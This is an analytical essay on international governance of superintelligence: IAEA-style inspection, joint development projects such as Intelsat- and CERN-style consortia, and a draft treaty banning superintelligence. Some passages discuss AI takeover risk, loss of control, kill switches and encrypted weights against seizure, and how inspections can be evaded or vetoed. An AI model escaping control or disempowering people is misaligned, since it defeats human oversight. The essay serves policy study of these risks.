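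Inspectors judge which gaps matter by a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it would need further enrichment. Critics think the plutonium figure is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. Accounting is also too imprecise for very large plants. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% leaves 80 kg in doubt, enough for ten bombs.

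Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits instead of relying on the accounting records.

These checks can show that declared material is where it should be, but not that the state declared everything. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, addresses that gap. A state that accepts it must also report uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and relevant research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary.

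IAEA inspectors report any breach to the agency's director general, who passes it to the 35 states on its Board of Governors. The board can declare the state non-compliant and refer it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but only the Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the whole UN or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either.

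### What the inspectors missed, and what they caught

Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was building equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, at secret sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. This failure led to the Additional Protocol.

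North Korea was nearly the reverse. Inspectors caught the lie in its first declaration, but other states could not agree on anything that would make it stop. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Chemical analysis of the IAEA's samples pointed to several operations over several years, and therefore to hidden plutonium. The agency demanded access to two waste sites, and North Korea refused. The board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, and a deal with the United States the following year froze the programme for a time. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced that it was leaving the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

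In a third case, inspectors were right and governments ignored them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and then found no such programme in their own searches.

The Iraqi failure suggests that inspectors could miss a secret superintelligence project, though better rights of access might expose one. The North Korean failure is harder to fix. The Security Council did not stop North Korea in the more than thirteen years between its false declaration and its nuclear test, and a state close to superintelligence might need only months to reach it.

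### Technology in exchange for restraint

States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they got something in return. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to spread the civilian benefits of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager studied this bargain as a general remedy for technology races in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The leader in a race shares knowledge that has peaceful uses, and in return the laggard leaves the race. As an invented example, suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100. Staying in the race is worth 10 to it, so an offer of peaceful technology worth 15 should persuade it to stop. The leader then has one fewer rival and less reason to rush.

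However, the laggard could take the technology and go on racing in secret. If what it has learned raises its chance of winning to 20%, cheating is worth 15 plus 20, or 35. To remove the temptation, inspectors must have a more than 57% chance of catching a cheat before it gains anything. If the shared knowledge instead raises the laggard's chance of winning to 60%, cheating is worth 75 and inspectors must succeed more than 80% of the time. Inspection therefore has to be better when the peaceful technology more closely resembles the dangerous kind.

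India illustrated the danger in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Peaceful and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because the same model may help both a ministry of health and a weapons laboratory. But a model is easier to withdraw than a reactor, because a developer can provide it over the internet, keep the parameters on its own computers and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. That would make the bargain easier to enforce, but it would also leave the customers very dependent on the supplier.

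Ho and colleagues suggest using access to their collaborative's technology as an inducement of this kind. Wright (2026) reports in *America First* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a version too in July 2026, when he called for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

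### What the advocates want

Altman made his best-known proposal in May 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post written with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers used and secured their models. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. They wanted the agency to deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global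 Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

OpenAI has not dropped the idea, but it now emphasizes common standards. In February 2026 Altman still said that the world "may need something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). By September he was asking the UN Security Council for common standards of testing and oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that week, includes a section headed "The United States should lead".

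In OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman ask all the leading developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They cite the race between developers as the reason. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The 2023 proposal included an inspector but didn't set a clear threshold, which the new one begins to do.

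Others start from the experience of international organisations. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that its members had declared. Robinson had already called for binding rules as chair of The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women. She said in 2024 that the risks of AI "cannot be left to voluntary agreements between corporations and a small number of nations".

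The most developed recent plan is less ambitious than either. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments strengthen their regulators, and give governments a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, object that Altman's article on a US-led forum never mentions the UN, where every country has a seat. Most countries will live with the effects of advanced AI without building any, so an agency run by the builders would leave them in the same position as Australia in June.

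Their agency could begin work soon, partly because it would threaten nobody, but it would do little to stop a developer determined to rush. Judged by Bostrom's argument, the 2023 proposal is more relevant. It is also harder to get, because the current US administration rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

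### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

Nuclear safeguards centre on accounting, which can reveal a theft of plutonium because the owner's stock shrinks. Accounting has no real equivalent for finished models, because a thief can take a copy while the original stays in place, then make many more. Bayer (2025) calls the comparison with the IAEA only partly valid, because AI development is decentralised and moves fast.

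Advocates reply that inspectors should concentrate on training, before a model exists that could be copied. Training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and Ho and colleagues note that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain. Whether inspectors could keep track of the chips and data centres is a separate technical question. Even if they could, inspection would become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Inspectors could delay the spread of a dangerous capability by some years but could not prevent it. The delay would still be very valuable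 if the main danger depends on who builds superintelligence first and how carefully they build it.

Inspectors would also need a threshold equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and gives one number for very different models, provided that everyone uses the same texts and the same way of counting. But nobody has shown that people lose control of models at a particular perplexity, whereas physics connects 8 kg of plutonium to a bomb. Two models with the same score could also behave very differently once a developer has trained them to act as agents. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, only that it should depend on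 whether people can still monitor what models do.

Private companies lead AI development, but this is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it seems. Chemical companies are private too, and the OPCW inspects more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. Governments sign the treaty and then pass laws that oblige companies to let inspectors in. Unlike North Korea, a company has a government above it and cannot withdraw from the law. Trade secrets are a harder problem. An inspector at a chemical plant needs to know whether it makes listed substances, but an AI inspector might have to see training methods that a rival would pay billions for. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing these methods.

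The objection that an agency would be too slow is harder to answer. Six years passed between the exposure of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol, and each state then had to decide whether to accept it. An agency for AI could avoid some of this delay if its treaty fixed only the principles and let experts revise the technical rules. ICAO's council already adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and states that cannot meet a standard must report the difference. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing states, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". Ho and colleagues warn that countries that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to recruit later. None of these measures would speed up the slowest part, which is deciding what to do about a powerful state that breaks the rules.

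#### Leaders and followers

A deeper problem with copying the IAEA is that it mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, to stop them from getting any. The five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections of civilian sites, and the agency has never had the authority to count their warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had reason to support the IAEA because it constrained other states. They limited their own arms race through treaties with each other, which they verified with their own satellites and inspectors.

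An agency meant to prevent a reckless race to superintelligence would have to bind the leading developers first. One that closely copied the IAEA would instead leave them alone and stop other countries from catching up. That might make the world safer by reducing the number of competitors, but it would also entrench the leaders' advantage, which is the outcome that makes superintelligence a political problem. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for inspecting the leaders, and they required no global institution.

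*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against creating a very broad agency without a specific mandate. An inspectorate for the few largest training projects would at least avoid that criticism. Ho and colleagues favour a similar focus on systems that pose significant global risks, though they admit that it is hard to decide which systems qualify when last year's most advanced models are already outdated and widely available.

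### One agency or many

The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that a single agency is unlikely to emerge. It predicts a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no central authority above them.

Events since 2024 have mostly supported this. The UN has its panel and its Dialogue. Several governments' AI institutes compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The G7 discussed sharing incident reports at its 2026 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Nobody coordinates all of this, and the Global Network Initiative reports that participants in Geneva worried about governance fragmenting between regions.

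Having several overlapping bodies does little harm for many purposes. Two panels that assess the same risk can check each other's work, a state that dislikes one forum may still cooperate in another, and if one body fails, the rest can carry on. But gaps in coverage make inspection less valuable. If a network inspected every large data centre except those in one leading country, other countries would have much the same fear of falling behind. Developers could also work wherever the rules were weakest.

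The choice between one agency and many is not absolute, because a single inspectorate can operate within a regime complex, as the IAEA does in the nuclear order. That order also includes the NPT, a group of exporting states that restricts sales of nuclear equipment, the Security Council and the treaties between the superpowers. The IAEA relies on other parts of the order for its legal mandate and for enforcement. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would deliberately create a similar arrangement for AI. States would agree on general principles first and add protocols later, and the institutions could include a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards and a way to settle disputes.

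Carnegie's forecast is therefore compatible with an inspectorate but gives no reason to expect one. The international bodies that states have created for AI so far hold meetings, publish findings and compare test methods, and a government can take part in all of them without admitting foreign inspectors.

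## The case for a single joint development project

Inspection is meant to keep rival projects careful, but it leaves them as rivals. States could instead build the most advanced AI together, so that nobody has a rival to beat. If one body owned both projects in the two-developer example, it would collect the prize whichever team finished first, so it would gain nothing by rushing and would put the prize at risk.

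People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", but the phrase covers two different proposals. One is a research laboratory that states fund jointly while companies and governments carry on with their own projects, which would leave the race going. The other would end the race by giving the joint project a legal monopoly, with its members forbidding everyone else to train the most advanced models.

### The laboratory

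CERN's member states fund it in proportion to their national income. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has a single vote, so the largest contributor has no more votes than the smallest. The council decides most questions by simple majority.

The think tank Chatham House suggests that an AI laboratory on this pattern might have its own data centres and produce things that companies have little commercial reason to pay for, such as shared tests of models' robustness and tools for auditing them. It could also offer researchers a career outside the industry. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) sets out a European plan of this general kind.

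Such a laboratory would probably not have the most capable models, and would need companies' permission to study theirs. Chatham House also reports a concern that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could notice problems early. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that unless other developers pause, the laboratory will become one more developer, two or three generations behind.

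That criticism is fair if the laboratory's purpose is to compete. If it instead finds safety methods that require little time or computing power and gives them away, careful developers would fall less far behind careless ones. That would ease the race without ending it, but only if developers adopted the methods.

### How Intelsat shared out power

Intelsat is a better model for a project that would earn money and affect national security. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, traces Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead to build a satellite network alone. It chose to bring in partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network for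 rich countries only.

The founding agreements of 1964 tied votes to each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Members also invested money and earned a return. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Even so, fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

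The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because the terms were temporary. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40%. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. A new assembly gave each state one vote, while other bodies still weighted votes by use or investment.

The Soviet Union answered with its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, but the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and most of its long-distance communication was domestic. China is much closer to the leaders in AI and has far more reason to want its own project.

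The temporary terms would also be harder to copy. The United States gave up later influence in return for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite, but with superintelligence the early choices may be the ones that matter. An ally that accepted a junior role until superintelligence was built, on a promise of better terms afterwards, might have nothing left to bargain with if the United States broke the promise.

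### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this history to propose a plan, with a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but wanted something concrete enough to criticise.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the chip industry depends on their companies. Taiwan is just as essential to that industry, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

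Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations outside the project unless the project approved and was allowed to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The remaining countries would lose all trade in AI.

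The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. The author accepts that drawback because a large lead would let the project pause for some months at a dangerous point without being overtaken.

#### A vote on releasing a model

Votes follow equity, which the plan divides as follows.

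| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Half of the 10% goes to countries equally and half according to population. If every country qualified, India would receive a little under 1%. Companies and individuals can own shares but cannot vote.

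Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what values and limits it is trained to have, and when to deploy a model or release its weights (its trained parameters).

Suppose the United States wants to release a model's weights, and that countries have bought the whole 23% and every share carries a vote. The United States has 52% of the vote and needs 66.7%. The other eight founders have 15% between them, so if they all agree, the total reaches 67%, which is just enough. If New Zealand holds 1% and refuses, the total falls to 66% and the United States has to find support elsewhere. Six of the nine founders must also agree, so any four can block the release however small their shares are. The other countries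 cannot force a release on the United States, because together they have only 48%.

But the draft treaty omits the founders' rule. Under its text, the United States could combine its 52% with the 23% that other countries had bought and release the weights against the wishes of all eight allies. If companies bought the 23% instead, those shares would carry no votes, so the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. If the treaty counted only shares that can vote, the United States could make every major decision alone.

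Lawyers could easily correct this, but it shows how much the allies' protection depends on one clause. The treaty's list of major decisions also leaves out starting or pausing a training run. Members would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on which safeguards each stage of development requires, but within that policy Washington could decide how fast to proceed.

#### Guarding against a takeover

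The plan adds other safeguards to its voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States, in case the American government tried to seize the data centres once AGI existed. The leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

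These safeguards would make a sudden takeover harder, but they have limits. A model can be encrypted in storage, but chips have to decrypt the weights to run it, so protection depends on hardware that keeps the weights from whoever controls the building. A kill switch in an American data centre would have to survive an attempt by American engineers to remove it. If any one founder could use the switch, a quarrel with a single ally could stop the whole project.

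To persuade the United States to accept even these limits, its allies could share the very large bill, contribute researchers and promise it first place in the queue for chips. In a harder negotiation, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the only ones that can print the most advanced chips. The author admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that missing out could leave them powerless.

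### Putting chips behind the monopoly

A ban on outside projects needs enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarises a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, for two institutions that would support each other. An inspectorate would check how countries used their computing power, and only countries that accepted its rules could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A "CERN for AI" would bring the largest training runs into one facility and share the resulting models under the inspectorate's supervision. Countries that accepted inspection would gain access to these models, and the control of chips would make it hard for other countries to build their own.

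Belfield (2025) sets out the full version of the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and the joint project changes considerably. He keeps the inspectorate and adds a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. But he drops the comparison with CERN, because advanced AI has far more military uses than particle physics. He considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", and proposes instead that the United States build frontier AI with its allies and leading companies, much as it developed the F-35 fighter.

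This partnership would start with a pilot project. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. The remaining private and national projects would join it over the same period. Belfield's plan would create something close to a monopoly gradually, whereas Forethought's treaty would impose one at the start.

The allies in his plan would have less formal power than those in Forethought's. He expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the allies, who could object or leave. Their threat to leave would matter most while the project still needed their money and equipment, and might matter very little once it had a working superintelligence.

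Belfield compares this partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, but they explain why he thinks a difficult project is worth attempting.

#### A worldwide monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that MAGIC be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI and that its members ban all other training runs above a set size. They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would have covered any run larger than about a twentieth of that. Work on narrow systems, such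 as those that read medical scans, could continue.

Researchers would work in an extremely secure facility with no connection to the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would first try to match existing models with designs that they could prove safe, and would increase capability slowly only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. The monopoly would allow the researchers to be this patient. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that supports the same consortium, combines it with a worldwide cap on computing power so that the researchers would have nobody to race against.

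Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence for the safer designs. If those designs were never developed, MAGIC would amount to a long ban and a research institute. They also acknowledge that a single facility might produce fewer ideas than many competing groups. They do not address whether states would agree to the plan.

All these monopolies, like inspection, would become harder to enforce as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Belfield says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread a training run over many distant sites. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit, but that would bring more organisations and smaller data centres under the ban.

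### Bostrom's objections

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) criticises both the CERN and Intelsat models. He prefers companies with shareholders around the world, but his objections deserve an answer whether or not that alternative is better.

#### Keeping secrets

CERN can employ people from many countries because it has little reason to hide its physics. An AGI project with a similarly international staff, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection, would struggle to stop spies from taking ideas, code or models before anyone had made them safe. Bostrom thinks preventing such theft could be daunting even for a group of allies.

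Belfield answers that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with some allies, and that its own security services could guard the project's data centres. It would also be easy to improve on the existing companies' security. He wrote in 2024 that none of them had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so they could not reliably stop criminal gangs, let alone hostile states. A government project could require background checks and sealed workplaces, though he expects these to slow research and drive some staff away.

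The Manhattan Project provides evidence for both sides. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was among several people who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Some of the other spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped all the leaks. For a small group of close allies, this objection is a reason for strict security but not a decisive argument against joint work. It remains very strong against a project that recruits from every country, because dividing up a model's weights does not stop a researcher from remembering how to train one.

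#### Delay and expense

Bostrom also doubts that an international project could be set up quickly or keep pace with companies. It would need large amounts of public money, and existing developers would probably prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for governments.

Intelsat is the best evidence that a joint international project can move quickly. The partners signed their agreements two years after Congress passed the law that committed the United States to a global network, and the first satellite went up eight months later. They moved this fast by starting with a small group and leaving the hardest questions for later. An AGI project could do the same and hire companies that already have staff and data centres. Once its monopoly was in force, the project could also work slowly, because no one would be close behind.

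Getting to that point would be difficult. Companies would continue to advance during the negotiations, which might take longer than they did in 1964. The Europeans could not build a rival satellite system then and had to accept most American terms, whereas America's allies now control parts of the chip supply chain and could hold out for more. The cost is also rising. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Bostrom's objection therefore becomes stronger the longer governments wait, and it may already be decisive if AGI is only a year or two away.

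#### Promises that a later Congress can break

Bostrom also objects that the legal basis of a joint project could be weak. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on the atomic bomb, and in 1944 they agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war unless both sides chose to end it. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Even a formal treaty gives limited protection, because American courts follow a later law that clearly overrides it. The US Constitution protects private property more firmly, by requiring compensation when the government takes it.

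Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are a partial answer because they do not depend on an American court. Bostrom suggests combining legal protections with physical ones, and concedes that the American government has used emergency powers to freeze or seize foreign owners' assets. His comparison gives allies good reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but a government prepared to break a treaty for the sake of superintelligence might not respect shareholders either.

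#### Rivals that stay outside

Bostrom's most damaging point is that a joint project does not stop anyone from running another. Intelsat did not prevent the creation of Intersputnik, and even a very large AI project would probably not absorb enough of the world's chips and talent to leave competitors far behind. Preventing rival projects would require a separate agreement in which every capable country gave up its own.

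For this reason, the proposals for a monopoly include bans and controls on chips. Bostrom replies that if states were willing to close their own projects, they might do so in favour of a single company in which they could buy shares. He concedes that they might yield more readily to an intergovernmental body than to an American corporation. That is an advantage for the joint project, but it matters only once governments are willing to give up their own.

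An allied project could still merge the American companies and prevent a second race between democracies, and it might have a long enough lead to be careful. But China would face a single, better-funded competitor under American control. Belfield hopes that allied partners would make a surprise attack harder to plan in secret, and that the project could show Beijing some of its safety assessments. Forethought would offer China membership, but only by letting it buy part of the 23% alongside other buyers. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power seems unlikely to close its own programme on those terms. Better terms for China would make agreement more likely, but they would also require the United States to share control, and perhaps its most sensitive research, with the country it most fears losing control to.

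## The case for a treaty banning superintelligence until it is safe

Members of a joint project would have to agree on who controls the superintelligence they build. A ban would postpone that question, because nobody would build superintelligence while the ban lasted. The United States and China would also be giving up the same thing, which may be easier to agree on than having one of them join a project that the other leads.

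The main reason for a ban, however, is the belief that developers do not know how to control a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by their colleagues, sets out the reasoning and a draft treaty. Developers train a model by adjusting up to trillions of parameters until it performs well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can tell from the parameters how it would act in a very different situation. Developers can retrain a chatbot that misbehaves, but they might not get a second attempt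 with a system capable of disempowering humanity.

If they are right, supervision cannot make the project safe. Aviation inspectors can check an aeroplane because engineers already know what makes one safe. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". An agency could prevent carelessness, but it could not tell developers how to align their systems.

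The case for a ban does not require certainty about extinction. MIRI (2026) itself calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome", but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. But the alternatives to a ban matter more at 10% than they would if extinction were nearly certain, because someone who puts the risk at 10% has to consider how far a well-run laboratory could reduce it.

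### The campaign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American research and campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

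The institute has since asked for measures that a country could take alone. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called for licences before development and release, and for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

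Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, helped write the 2023 proposal for MAGIC, a single worldwide developer. He now argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Persuasion*. The byline is Miotti's, though some summaries credit the essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose column appears in the magazine.

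Miotti argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including that country, to build a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. If governments agreed with him, a treaty would need good inspectors more than heavy penalties. But Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

They still want governments to act before the danger is obvious. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to watch everything people do with it, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

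### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft treaty has fifteen articles. Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the agreement mostly limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

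| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | The developer needs no permission. |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer's government must report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it. |
| Above 10^24 | The agreement forbids the run. |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | The agreement forbids the run. |

The upper limit on training compute is the same as MAGIC's. It is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The treaty's technical staff could also allow larger training runs for purposes they judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

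A second limit would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore train a small model easily but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

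The draft also restricts research into more capable or efficient general-purpose training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips, because such advances would weaken both limits over time. Governments would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, and they could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

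American and Chinese officials would enforce the research rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor this way. They also suggest funding other work for specialists who lose their jobs, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

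#### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus and could admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, maintain a list of approved training methods and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

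Scher and colleagues compare the council to the much larger board of the IAEA, where no member has a veto. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the whole agreement without any other member's consent. This would allow quick decisions when the two agree, but other members could only make recommendations.

### An imaginary application from Lyon

Suppose France has joined the agreement, and a company in Lyon wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^23 operations. The company has 1,000 H100 chips, which could finish the training in about six days. Because it has more than 16 of these chips, they are already in a declared data centre where inspectors monitor their use.

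The run is above the lower limit, so France has to report it to the technical body before it begins. The report includes all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the number of operations. The technical body's staff may examine the data on site but may not take copies away. If the company withholds too much, the staff can refuse the application for that reason alone.

An American and a Chinese inspector then go to the data centre, and both must approve the run in writing. They compare the code with the list of approved methods and find a new technique for selecting training examples. The company expects it to make training five times as efficient. If it works, the model will be about as capable as one trained by older methods with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, well above the ban's threshold. The inspectors refuse to approve the run.

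The company could remove the technique and apply again. If the new application succeeded, the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. But the technique probably counts as restricted research, so the company would have to report it through a secure channel and could not publish it. France could ask the technical body to approve the technique, but either the United States or China could veto the approval.

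If the company went ahead without permission, the agreement would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. That is a serious presumption to make about what might be an AI model for drafting contracts, but inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have been able to do.

### Enforcement and leaving

A government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a challenge inspection, which requires the suspected country to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the draft, the United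 States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence services to find each other's secret sites.

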